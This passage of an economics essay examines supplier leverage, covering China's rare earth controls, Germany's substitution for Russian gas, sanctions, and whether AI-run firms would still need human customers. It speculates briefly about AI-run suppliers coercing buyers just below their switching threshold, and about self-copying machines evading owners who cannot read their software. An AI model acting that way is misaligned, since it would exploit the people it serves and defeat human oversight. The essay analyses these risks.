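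A dominant supplier can use export restrictions to slow down future competitors as well as to punish customers. On June 22 China barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and others to a list of companies it says help China's military. The ten include MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are central to American efforts to replace Chinese supplies (Kok 2026, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*). Analysts called the move largely symbolic because the companies buy little from China, but Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* forecasts higher costs and delays for American projects. For some magnet-making equipment, the IEA counts only one supplier outside China, which reportedly charges ten times as much.

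American buyers still did not have a steady supply. China exported record amounts of magnets in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, 2026). But its shipments to the United States fell to 512 tonnes in August, 13 percent less than a year earlier, shortly before Xi and Trump met in Washington (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026).

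### Does coercion defeat itself?

CSIS concludes that China's controls have backfired, because other countries are now building supply chains without China. By CSIS's count, the Trump administration has committed more than $7.3 billion to this effort. The Defense Department put $400 million into MP Materials, which owns the only active rare earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years. Sanderson cites an estimate that American plants announced or under construction could make up to 50,000 tonnes of magnets a year by 2030. The country imports only about 3,000 tonnes a year.

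Output has grown much less. In 2025 the MP Materials mine produced 8,900 tonnes of rare earth compounds and metals, the most in decades but only a third of what the United States used. That May the Australian company Lynas became the first outside China to produce commercial amounts of dysprosium oxide, at its plant in Malaysia. The IEA found that refining of rare earths became slightly less concentrated in 2025, while refining of most other critical minerals became more concentrated.

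These gains were too small to reduce China's leverage much by late 2026. Keen and Georges quote an analyst who expected no notable new capacity for heavy rare earths until 2027. In October 2026 France's envoy for strategic minerals said that substantial diversification would take three to five years (MiningMX's *West could diversify rare earths away from China within five years* (2026)). For magnets, the IEA expects existing plants outside China, even with planned expansions, to meet less than a fifth of demand outside China in 2035. Announced projects would help if companies built them, but a full supply chain would need about $60 billion over the next decade. Part of the American effort also replaces one dominant supplier with another. *Controlled scarcity* (Hsiao, 2026) describes it as a parallel supply chain inside a single company.

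Events after 2010 are also a reason for doubt. Japan lent to and invested in Lynas, and Japan and its manufacturers cut the country's total use of rare earths to 30 percent below the 2010 level. But Sanderson cites a report that China still supplied about 76 percent of Japan's rare earth imports in January 2026. Most other countries went back to buying cheap Chinese magnets once prices fell. China's share of world magnet production rose from about 50 percent in 2005 to 94 percent in 2024, so the 2010 dispute did not end its dominance.

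China can also undercut new competitors. It raised its production quotas in 2023 and 2024, Sanderson says, which helped push down prices and made foreign projects less profitable. Refineries outside the dominant country cost 20 to 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run, according to the IEA. A private investor therefore has to worry that China will relax its controls just as a new plant opens.

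If China lost its rare earth customers, it would lose little in sales, and its main loss would be leverage. In the first half of 2026 it earned only $308 million from exports of rare earth ore and metals, or about $600 million a year. Magnets bring in more, but a ten-point tariff cut on $300 billion of Chinese goods would save $30 billion a year, though American importers might keep much of that. Losing customers hurt the Arab oil producers far more because they lived on their oil revenue.

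Coercion pushes buyers to diversify, but a supplier can gain a lot before they finish. Ukraine needed almost seven years to stop buying directly from Russia, and oil importers needed about a decade to weaken OPEC. A supplier that cares mostly about the next few years might accept losing customers later. An AI-run supplier might judge the timing better than a government does, and keep its demands just below the level that would make customers pay for an alternative. Nobody has tested this, but if it's true, customers would be more likely to lose control slowly, as Amazon's sellers did, than to face a dramatic cutoff.

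Buyers diversify slowly even when it would add little to the price of the finished product. The IEA calculates that tripling rare earth prices would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of a car. But rare earths account for about 40 percent of a magnet's cost, so a magnet maker that pays extra for non-Chinese metal will lose orders to one that doesn't. Carmakers would have to agree to pay the higher price even in years when Chinese magnets were cheap and plentiful. The Pentagon's $110 guarantee is a promise of this kind. A group of hospitals that helped a second company start making an anaesthetic would likewise have to keep buying from it after the first manufacturer cut its price.

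## How well can buyers replace what is cut off?

How much a buyer loses in a cutoff depends less on the price of the missing input than on how easily the buyer can use something else. In 2025, carmakers closed factories because they lacked rare earths worth less than 1 percent of a car's value. Germany lost its main supplier of natural gas in 2022 but went through only a mild recession.

### Why a cheap input can be costly to lose

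Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 operations a year at a cost of $5,000 each, and every operation needs one dose of an anaesthetic that costs $50, or 1 percent of the cost of the operation. One year the manufacturer delivers only 700 doses. If an equally good drug is available for $100, the hospital buys 300 doses of it and its costs rise by $15,000, or 0.3 percent. If no other drug works, it has to cancel 300 operations, or 30 percent of its surgery, even though it still has the surgeons, nurses and operating theatres to perform them.

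Most cases fall in between. The hospital might numb only part of the body for some patients and save the scarce drug for the rest. Economists measure how far buyers can adapt with the elasticity of substitution. It is roughly the percentage by which buyers reduce their use of an input, relative to everything else they use, when its relative price rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.1, a 10 percent price rise reduces use by about 1 percent. An elasticity of zero means production needs the input in a fixed proportion, such as one dose per operation, whatever its price.

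### The forecasts for Germany

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it supplied about 55 percent of Germany's gas. On March 7, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast in *What if?* (2022) that losing all Russian energy would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 percent of GDP in the first year. They expected no great difficulty replacing the oil and coal. For gas, they assumed that other suppliers could quickly provide only another 5 percent of German consumption, and that power stations could save almost 20 percent of that consumption by burning coal instead. Everyone else would then have to manage with about 30 percent less gas.

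The more detailed of the two models follows goods between 30 industries in about 40 countries, so a German firm that can't make a product without gas can import that product instead. The model gave a loss of only 0.2 to 0.3 percent, but it combines gas, electricity and water into a single product, which makes gas look easier to replace than it is.

The simpler model treats Germany as one producer that combines gas with everything else:

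share of output that remains = (s × g^k + 1 − s)^(1/k), where k = 1 − 1/elasticity

Here s is the share of gas in the country's spending, about 1 percent, and g is the fraction of the gas still available. If 70 percent of the gas is available and the elasticity is 0.1, k is −9 and 97.7 percent of output remains, a loss of 2.3 percent. The economists rounded this up to 3 percent to allow for effects the model leaves out, such as households buying less of other things when their heating bills rise.

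The table applies the same formula to other elasticities and to a 20 percent cut, which is close to what later happened. The top and bottom rows are limits that the formula approaches.

| Elasticity | Loss of output with 20% less gas | Loss of output with 30% less gas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.18 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.04 | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| 0.02 | 12.1% | 23.1% |
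| 0 | 20% | 30% |

The choice of 0.1 was cautious compared with earlier research. The journal version, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2024), cites a review of past studies that found an average of 0.18 for gas within the first year.

Industry expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans wanted to "destroy our entire economy". Loss estimates in studies paid for by trade unions and business groups reached 12 percent of GDP or more. Many warnings were about cascades, in which a gas shortage would lead to shortages of glass, then medicine bottles, then medicines in hospitals. Chancellor Olaf Scholz sided with industry and called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work".

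### How Germany managed without Russian gas

Germany kept buying, but Russia cut deliveries through the main pipeline in June 2022 and stopped them on August 31. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) examines how the country coped between July 2022 and March 2023. Moll and Schularick had also helped write the forecast, so they were assessing their own work. Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its average consumption in the same months of 2019 to 2021, while new supplies from elsewhere came to about 34 percent of that average. Norway provided almost half of the new supplies, and much of the rest was liquefied gas brought by ship from countries such as the United States and Qatar.

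Germans also used 20 percent less gas. Industry cut its use by 26 percent, which accounted for over 60 percent of the saving, while households and small businesses cut theirs by 17 percent. Power stations, which the forecasters had counted on, saved only 2 percent, because a drought had reduced hydropower and many French nuclear reactors were out of service. The extra supply and the savings together exceeded the loss, so Germany could put more gas into storage.

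Some firms replaced the gas, for example by switching a glass furnace to fuel oil. Others found another source for the products they had made with gas. BASF sharply cut ammonia production in Ludwigshafen and made ammonia at its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was much cheaper. BASF had warned of economic ruin, but within months it said its main German site could run on half its usual gas.

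Households had begun to save gas in March 2022, before most of their bills rose. The government later gave them a credit based on their past consumption instead of capping the price. A household that had used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and faced a price of 25 cents got €1,040 off its bill, and still saved another 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it didn't use. Under a 12-cent cap, it would have saved only 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Mild weather also helped a little, but Moll and colleagues estimate that it explains less than 13 percent of the gas saved in 2022.

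GDP grew by almost 2 percent in 2022 as a whole, though it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and by 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2023. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by close to 20 percent, but the rest of industry declined only slightly. The feared cascade did not happen, mostly because firms could import the energy-intensive products they used.

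### Did the forecast deserve to be right?

The predictions of collapse were wrong, but the outcome is weaker evidence for the forecasters' model than it seems. The forecasters had expected a 30 percent shortfall, but Germany ended up 20 percent short because foreign suppliers provided far more than the 5 percent they had assumed. This difference matters because, at an elasticity of 0.05, the table shows that a 20 percent cut reduces output by 2.7 percent and a 30 percent cut reduces it by 11.3 percent.

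The economist François Geerolf made a related criticism before the outcome was known, in *The “Baqaee-Farhi approach” and a Russian gas embargo* (2023), a paper from the German trade unions' research foundation. Geerolf objected to the claim that even a little substitution makes a drastic difference. With 30 percent less gas, an elasticity of 0.04 gives a loss of 15.3 percent, which is not so far from the 30 percent loss with no substitution at all. About a quarter of the published estimates for gas are 0.05 or lower. The studies covered different countries and customers, so the spread of their estimates doesn't quite give the odds for Germany, but it does make a narrow forecast hard to justify.

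Geerolf also doubted that a single elasticity could describe the whole process. A chemical plant can find another way to heat a tank, but it can't replace the gas it uses as a raw material, so the elasticity might fall as a shortage gets worse. In the simple model, a 30 percent cut at an elasticity of 0.1 raises the price of gas 35-fold but lowers GDP by only 2.3 percent. Geerolf thought that many firms would shut down completely at such prices.

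Bachmann and colleagues reply that elasticities very close to zero lead to absurd results. At exactly zero, any shortage would make gas so valuable that the country's whole income would go to gas and wages would fall to nothing. They also think managers mistake the limits of their own machines for the limits of the economy. A furnace may need a fixed amount of gas for each unit it produces, but the country can import the product instead.

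The events of 2022 allow a rough check. Spending on gas rose from about 1 percent of national spending to a peak of about 4 percent while gas consumption fell by a fifth, so the price must have risen about fivefold. This implies an elasticity of about 0.14, well above the values that worried Geerolf. At 0.14 the formula gives a loss of only about 0.5 percent, but GDP over the following year was 1.9 percent below what Germany's main research institutes had forecast in spring 2022. Other things, such as rising interest rates, could explain part of the difference. Moll and colleagues think the forecast's biggest omission was the drop in other spending when energy prices rise.

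Energy-intensive industry has not recovered. Clean Energy Wire's *Energy-intensive industries in Germany see 15-percent production fall* reports that its output was 15.2 percent lower in March 2026 than in February 2022, while output across all industry was down 9.5 percent. Energy-intensive branches made up about a sixth of industrial production, so the rest of industry must have fallen by roughly 8 percent. Gas can't be the only reason for that, because German manufacturers have also lost sales to Chinese competitors. Energy-intensive output fell another 1.7 percent in July 2026 alone, according to Destatis' *Production in July 2026* (2026). Geerolf had warned that factories might not reopen after a long shutdown, and that imports would strengthen their foreign rivals.

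Importing ammonia was a cheap way for Germany to get through the winter, but it could put workers in Ludwigshafen out of a job. It also replaced some of the country's dependence on foreign gas with dependence on foreign chemicals.

A single hospital is in some ways more like the ammonia plant than like Germany. If it runs out of anaesthetic, its patients may be able to go to another hospital, and the national statistics will hardly change. But the hospital will still have empty operating theatres, and the anaesthetic's manufacturer will have leverage over it.

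The German government's fear of a cutoff may also have made it more cautious towards Russia than it needed to be. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could have stopped buying Russian gas at the end of March 2022 and still finished the winter with its storage 25 percent full. This assumes that other countries would have sold it as much gas as they did, though probably at higher prices. If so, the government was too cautious partly because it relied on advice from companies that profited from cheap Russian gas. A hospital could make the same mistake if it relied on its supplier to tell it how hard the supplier would be to replace.

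### How often do embargoes and sanctions work?

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg, is the best-known count of economic sanctions. Its third edition, from 2007, covers 204 cases since the First World War and rates 34 percent of them as at least partly successful. Sanctions succeeded in about half of the cases where the aim was modest, such as the release of a prisoner, but in only about three in ten where the aim was to change a government.

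The researchers scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case would just qualify if the country got part of what it wanted (3) and the sanctions helped substantially (3).

Robert Pape argued in 1997 that this was much too generous. He reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, about 4 percent of all the cases. He thought military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and in eight the target had not given in at all. Elliott answered that sanctions can contribute to a result without achieving it alone. The two were partly answering different questions, since Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace war.

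Counts like these can also miss successes. Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that sanctions often work best as threats, because a target that expects to give in has good reason to do so before the sanctions start. A hospital can't estimate its own chances of holding out from these figures either, because many of the cases involved aid or bank accounts, and governments will put up with hardship for reasons of pride or survival that a hospital doesn't have.

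The research is more useful on alternative suppliers. When the United States stopped buying Cuban sugar in 1960, the Soviet Union bought it instead and supplied Cuba with oil. Hufbauer and colleagues call such helpers "black knights". Elena McLean and Taehee Whang found in 2010 that sanctions are more likely to succeed if the target's main trading partners support them. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), Bryan Early showed that much of the trade that undermines American sanctions comes from firms looking for a profit, often in countries allied with the United States, so helpers don't need to sympathize with the target.

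### What a buyer needs in order to switch

Germany had time, equipment that could handle the new gas, and suppliers with gas to spare and no reason to side with Russia. If AI systems ran every efficient supplier of the things a hospital needs, and many of these systems were similar, some of these conditions might still hold.

Buyers can replace much more if they have time. In the studies that Bachmann and colleagues cite, the average elasticity for gas is 0.18 in the first year and 0.68 after that. German firms had some time to adjust, because prices had been high for almost a year before the pipeline closed and Russia reduced the flow in steps. An AI-run manufacturer could stop deliveries overnight, so a long notice period in the contract would be valuable to the buyer. AI could also help the hospital's engineers and pharmacists find a substitute in days instead of months, but it would do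 little to shorten the time it takes to build a factory or to see how patients respond to a new drug.

Spare capacity helps only buyers who can afford it. Europe got its extra liquefied gas by offering very high prices for cargoes that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Asia's imports fell by about a fifth in 2022, though part of that was due to China's slow recovery from the pandemic. A small hospital might also be outbid, especially if AI-run firms want the same electricity or chemicals. Efficient suppliers also have little reason to keep machines idle in case a competitor's customer needs them. AI-run suppliers might be able to expand faster than human-run ones, but later expansion would not help a hospital with a shortage this week.

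Germany had no terminal for liquefied gas when Russia invaded Ukraine, so it relied at first on terminals in neighbouring countries, mainly the Netherlands, Belgium and France. Its first terminal opened in December 2022, and the new terminals supplied only 3 percent of the country's normal gas consumption that winter. Compatible software might be easier to arrange in an AI-run economy, because developers that use the same model might write programs that work together. For pipes, pumps and infusion machines, a hospital would still need shared standards, and a dominant supplier would have reason to resist them.

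It is hardest to say whether the suppliers would act independently. Norway increased its sales because it wanted the money and had no wish to help Russia. During the 1973 oil embargo, countries that Arab producers had banned could still get oil from others. Using the same AI model would not by itself make suppliers act together. Humans run both Norway and Russia, yet the two countries acted independently. Two copies of a model that work for competing owners also have different profits to maximize. In a simulated vending contest, an AI agent proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

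Suppliers that use the same model could still all turn the hospital away without any agreement, because each judged it a bad credit risk or its orders too small. A fault in the model could also stop all of them on the same day, as can already happen when AI services share a cloud provider. And if one developer could change the instructions of every supplier's AI, the hospital would in effect have a single supplier.

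A hospital could test some of this in advance by placing small orders with several suppliers while its main one was still delivering. It would learn whether their products worked with its machines and whether they would serve it at all. But it couldn't learn from a few small orders how a supplier would behave in a cutoff, when every other hospital was trying to order too. A less efficient supplier run by people could then be worth a great deal. If it charged $500 for the $50 anaesthetic, an operation would cost 9 percent more, which is far better than cancelling it. However, the hospital couldn't be sure that such a supplier would find enough customers to stay in business until the cutoff.

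## Would AI-run suppliers need human customers?

A hospital that can't replace its supplier may hope that the supplier can't replace its customers either. Norway sold Germany more gas in 2022 because it wanted the money, and an AI-run drug manufacturer might keep serving hospitals for the same reason. The reassuring argument goes like this:

- An AI-run supplier needs revenue to keep operating.
- All revenue comes in the end from people, who buy things for their own use. A steel mill may sell only to other firms, but those firms make cars and kettles.
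- AI-run suppliers therefore can't afford to lose their human customers.

This describes today's economy fairly well. Ikeuchi, in *Economics in the Age of AI*, summarizes a version of the argument from a 2026 paper by Falk and Tsoukalas, who warn that AI layoffs could cut workers' incomes, weaken consumer demand and so hurt the firms themselves. But even if firms as a group need customers, no single firm has much reason to protect those customers' incomes. A firm that replaces a worker on $50,000 a year saves the whole salary and loses only the few dollars the worker used to spend on its products.

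### What a supplier uses revenue for

An AI-run drug manufacturer needs electricity, chemicals, computer chips and repairs. Money is useful to it because other firms accept money for those things. If AI-run firms provide them all and also buy what the manufacturer makes, it doesn't need human customers.

A supplier needs revenue only in the sense that it must offer something to whoever controls its inputs. If people control the land or power stations that a drug manufacturer uses, it has to deal with them even if they never buy its pills. The manufacturer could manage without people's money if AI-run firms controlled everything it needs.

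### Firms that sell only to each other

*Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes where this could lead. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, each time because this is more profitable. Then an algorithm-run investment fund buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials instead of into family cars. If this happened everywhere, firms could go on building mines, roads and factories for each other, and the economy would grow without providing anything for people.

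Alexander's smallest example has two firms. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. In 1937, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which a system like this can grow if the firms put everything they produce back into production.

Suppose that each robot takes 0.8 units of steel to make, and that producing each unit of steel wears out 0.8 robots. The firms start with 100 robots and 100 units of steel. One period later they have 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125 of each. If they reinvest all of it, they grow by 25 percent every period:

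growth factor = share of output reinvested ÷ input needed per unit of output = 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25

Now suppose 20 percent of the output goes to people who supply nothing in return. The firms make 125 of each good, hand over 25, and start again with 100, so they don't grow. If they hand over 10 percent, they grow by 12.5 percent. If they hand over more than 20 percent, they shrink.

In von Neumann's model, workers' food and other necessities are inputs to production, much like fuel. If robots do all the work, production doesn't require that food, and the system grows fastest without it.

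The steel firm would still sell to any human customer who outbid the robot maker, but people would lose ground through competition. If one group of firms gave people 10 percent of its output and another gave them nothing, the second group would grow about eightfold relative to the first over 20 periods, without hostility on either side.

The example leaves out scarcity. Von Neumann assumed that natural resources could expand without limit, but making steel requires ore, land and power, so no real economy could grow by 25 percent a period forever. Whether scarcity helps people depends on who owns the scarce resources.

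People could lose most of their share of the market and still buy more than before, if the economy grew fast enough. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a dual economy in which AI systems respect people's property and both sides accumulate capital, but the human share gradually vanishes.

National statistics might not show a shift from human to AI customers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a runaway case in which measured GDP rises rapidly because of transactions between AI agents, while the agents' use of resources reduces what is left for people. It also describes a stable case in which output grows fast enough to supply both people and agents.

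### Could such a loop start?

Alexander also gave a reason to doubt that firms could do without human customers. The first firms had to sell to people, the next firms sold to those firms, and so on. Every firm should therefore serve people, directly or indirectly, because nobody has a reason to pay for a loop of firms that serves no one.

The exceptions would be accidents. Two pricing programs once reacted to each other until they pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. Long supply chains could also drift away from what people want. If a hundred layers of firms stood between a shopper and a mine, and each layer passed on 99 percent of what the layer before it wanted, only about 37 percent of what the shopper wanted would reach the mine.

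The economists Ely and Szentes (2024) model this drift formally in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, people own every firm and all the electricity, and can unplug any machine. Each machine's software has it make a set number of copies of itself, then use the rest of its output to make goods for people. In an efficient economy, every machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself. But a copying error might produce a machine that makes 1.01 copies.

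If buyers can read the software perfectly, they pay nothing for the surplus machines. Firms then lose money on the faulty type and give it less electricity until it dies out. If buyers have only imperfect signals about what a machine produces, they will often miss a small fault. Ely and Szentes prove that as the fault gets smaller, the market's penalty shrinks faster than the machine's advantage in copying itself. Undetected machines that each made 1.01 copies of themselves could grow from one in a million to half of all machines in about 1,400 generations. Another error could then produce a machine that made 1.02 copies. The only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

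The model allows people to respond only through prices, so nobody can rewrite the software, recall a faulty machine or pass a law against extra copies. The proof shows where the economy would end up but not how long it would take to get there, so the owners might have plenty of time to notice the shops emptying. But the result gives good reason to doubt that owning the machines and having an off switch would be enough for people who can't tell what their machines are doing.

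A loop would also need funding until it could pay for itself. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) calls this turning point "automation breakaway", which comes when savings from the income of machines and AI labour are enough to pay for further automation. Before then, automation can undermine its own funding, because workers who earn less also save less.

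Suppose an economy produces 100 and needs to invest 30 to keep automating. Workers earn 60 and save 10 percent. The owners of machines and AI earn 40 and save 60 percent. Total savings are 6 + 24 = 30, so automation still depends on the workers' savings. Then AI takes over more jobs, wages fall to 45 and the owners' income rises to 52. The owners now save 31.2, which is enough to fund automation without the workers' savings, even though output has fallen to 97.

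Breakaway can therefore become easier to sustain even while automation lowers output, which is one of Edhan and Hellman's main results. They also find that adding AI labour always increases the savings available for more automation, but lowers workers' total income only if AI is a close enough substitute for them. Investors who expect wages to fall may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful.

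These results assume a fixed savings rate for each kind of income, although owners might save a different share as they get richer. They also concern savings rather than sales. The owners in the model could all be people, and they spend the 40 percent of their income that they don't save. An economy past breakaway no longer needs workers' money, but it may still produce mainly for human shareholders.

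### People as owners, landlords and lawmakers

People who no longer work could still direct the economy if they owned the firms. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of corporation that AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. The owners could take its assets as dividends and wind it up, and governments could tax it and share out the proceeds. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* recommends a sovereign wealth fund, like Alaska's, which would keep demand strong by giving everyone a stake in the growing income from capital.

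People could then steer production by spending their dividends. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) argues that a fully automated economy should provide what people want, as shown by what they buy, and that profit-seeking firms can in principle do this about as well as an ideal central plan. By this standard, nothing is wrong with the two-firm economy that gives people 20 percent of its output and doesn't grow, because it uses its whole surplus for people's benefit.

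Ownership could protect people very well, but the protection would come from the law, not from firms needing customers. If a robot maker pays its shareholders $1 million and they spend it on robots, the firm gets its money back but has fewer robots than if it had paid nothing. It pays the dividend because a court would make it pay, so the shareholders' protection depends on the courts.

The hospital also doesn't have the owners' power. A shareholder who wants a bigger dividend may welcome the drug manufacturer's price increases. And many people own very little. Trammell and Ho (2026) warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that if AI takes most jobs, people who had few savings beforehand could be unable to support themselves without redistribution. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that if the law let AI systems own property and decide what to consume, people would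 also have to share their influence over prices with those systems.

People also own things that AI-run firms need. Ikeuchi expects land, energy and rare metals to stay scarce even in a fully automated society. If people own the land under the steelworks, the rent they receive pays for a real input. In the two-firm example, landowners who acted together could charge up to 20 percent of output before growth stopped. They would get less if they competed with each other, or if the firms could move to a country with cheaper land.

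They would keep this leverage only as long as they kept the land. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out that AI systems would have a reason to trade with people for resources only until the resources had changed hands. A council would therefore do better to lease a power station site, for example for ten years, than to sell it, because it could bargain again when the lease ended.

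Governments also have leverage over AI-run suppliers because they issue permits, enforce contracts, and fund many hospitals and schools. Arbel and colleagues note that voters could ban AI from critical sectors, or allow AI-run firms to grow only after they had shown they could be trusted. A large supplier may treat even a small hospital well to avoid losing a valuable permit. But this leverage is weaker if the government depends on AI-run suppliers too.

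### What people could sell to AI systems

Salib and Goldstein are more optimistic than most about trade between people and AI. They want AI systems to have the right to own property, make contracts and sue, because they think trade would then be worth more to both sides than conflict. In their model, a side that attacks an unprepared opponent gains 5,000 once but has nobody left to trade with. A small trade gains each side only 3, but after 1,667 trades the total passes 5,000.

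This calculation counts a gain in the distant future as heavily as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but the total might never reach 5,000. If each trade is worth 0.06 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 5,000. If gains lose 10 percent of their value each year, the two sides would have to trade more than about 175 times a year for peace to be the better choice. A large economy could easily do that, as long as people still had something to sell.

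The argument that AI-run suppliers would need human customers rests on comparative advantage, which means being able to do a task while giving up less than someone else would. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but her half hour is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. An AI system that was better than people at everything might hire them for the same reason.

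The example works because there is only one Alice. If she could pay $50 for a copy of herself to do the return, Betty would have to charge less than $50 to keep the job. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a whole economy. Once AI can do all valuable work, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what a worker does, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero.

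That cost depends on what else the computing power could earn. If chips were so scarce that the ones needed for Betty's job could earn $300 designing drugs, she could still charge $300. But if firms could easily build more chips, they would keep doing so until a chip earned little more than it cost to make and run.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee anyone a living. Both sides can gain from a trade, but the gain may be tiny. If Betty can earn $40 a day and her food and rent cost $60 a day, she is better off working than not, but she still can't survive on her wages. A reader raised this objection in an online comment on *AI Rights for Human Safety*, and expected that new AI systems would eventually do every task for less than a person needs to live on. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) adds that rapid growth could raise the price of food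 if other uses competed for the same scarce resources, and cites the role of biofuels in recent famines as a precedent.

Dealing with people also takes time. If Alice had to spend 15 minutes explaining her finances to Betty, she would lose $250 of billing to save $200, so she would do the tax return herself. Patel's interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell (2026) covers the similar problem that human employees would be hard to integrate into a machine economy.

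Some work might stay human because the person is part of the product. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of concerts, where people may want human musicians even if robots can play just as well. This could keep many people employed, but mostly by other people. A town of musicians who played only for each other would still have to pay an outside firm for electricity, and to earn that money they would need an AI-run firm, or its owners, to want the music. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AI systems trained on human writing might come to prefer that people do certain tasks.

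Faster growth might make up for people having a smaller share of the economy. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Goldstein and Salib argue that people could be better off even if AI systems consumed half of everything, once the economy was more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If giving AI systems rights raised growth from 3 to 5 percent a year, the economy would pass that point after about 36 years. But the AI systems' share would have to stop at half, and in the dual economy it keeps rising.

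Even where trade continues, it may not give people much bargaining power. If Betty quits, Alice loses at most $200, or nothing if another accountant charges the same, but Betty could lose her livelihood.

### Who would lose more from a break?

A hypothetical hospital provides treatment worth $500 million a year and spends $5 million of that on an essential drug. It buys 60 percent of the drug, or $3 million worth, from one AI-run manufacturer. The manufacturer has sales of $60 million, so the hospital accounts for 5 percent of its revenue. The manufacturer makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales.

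If the hospital and the manufacturer stop trading, the manufacturer loses at most 30 percent of $3 million, or $900,000 a year, and less if it finds other buyers. The hospital is left with 40 percent of its usual supply. The table uses the German forecasters' formula for gas to estimate how much treatment the hospital would lose if it couldn't buy more of the drug elsewhere. The net loss is the value of that treatment minus the $3 million the hospital no longer pays the manufacturer.

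| Elasticity of substitution | Treatment lost | Hospital's net loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | $1.6 million |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | $4.4 million |
| 0.1 | 33% | $164 million |
| 0 | 60% | $297 million |

The hospital loses more in every row. In Emerson's terms, the hospital and the manufacturer each have some power over the other, but the manufacturer has far more. The manufacturer's position resembles Germany's in Hirschman's example, and the hospital's resembles Bulgaria's.

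A second source of the drug could reverse this. If another firm could supply the missing doses for 20 percent more, a break would cost the hospital only $600,000 a year, and the manufacturer would lose more than the hospital. Their losses would be equal if the extra cost of buying elsewhere matched the manufacturer's profit margin, which is 30 percent here. The manufacturer's loss would still be only a twentieth of its profit, so it could tolerate the break for years if it wanted to make an example of the hospital.

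The hospital could also join with other buyers. If similar hospitals buy the remaining 95 percent of the manufacturer's output, the manufacturer can't survive without them, and together they can demand a great deal. The reassuring argument is then right about customers as a group, even though each hospital is weak by itself. But if AI-run firms buy the other 95 percent, perhaps as a raw material, the hospital has nobody to join with, and losing every human customer would cost the manufacturer only $900,000 a year.

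## Can buyers check what they are sold?

A hospital can use its bargaining power only if it knows what it is getting. If a manufacturer quietly puts less of the active ingredient into its tablets, the hospital will keep paying full price and see no reason to complain. How easily it could find out depends on the product.

### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which people can judge before they pay, from experience goods, which they can judge only after use. A chair is mostly a search good and a tin of soup is an experience good. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality may stay hidden even after use. Car repairs are a common example, because a driver may never learn whether a part the garage replaced was worn out.

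Most of what a hospital buys is a mixture.

| Purchase | Visible before use | Visible in use | May stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The tariff | Voltage and power cuts | Whether the lines would survive a rare storm |
| Delivery schedule | Whether the planned times suit the operating list | Whether the vans arrive on time | Whether a cheaper or safer schedule was possible |
| Generic medicine | The label, and anything the hospital tests for | Strong, immediate effects | Slightly weak doses and rare or slow side effects |
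| Software update | Who issued it | Whether its functions work | A secret way in for intruders |

Electricity is the easiest of these to judge, since a meter can record its quality every second. Medicine is harder to judge unless its effect is obvious, as with an anaesthetic. Suppose a good antibiotic cures 90 percent of patients with a certain infection, and a weak batch cures 80 percent. A doctor who gives the weak batch to 20 patients can expect to cure 16 of them. But the good batch would also cure 16 or fewer in about 13 percent of groups of 20, so the doctor has little reason to suspect anything. By the usual statistical standards, the hospital would have to compare about 200 patients on each batch to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

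### The heparin that passed its test

Hospitals use heparin, a drug extracted from pig intestines, to prevent blood clots during heart surgery and dialysis. In 2008 more than half of the world's finished heparin was made from Chinese raw material, according to *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. Small village workshops processed the intestines, middlemen mixed the workshops' batches, and other firms refined the mixture, so one bad batch could contaminate many good ones.

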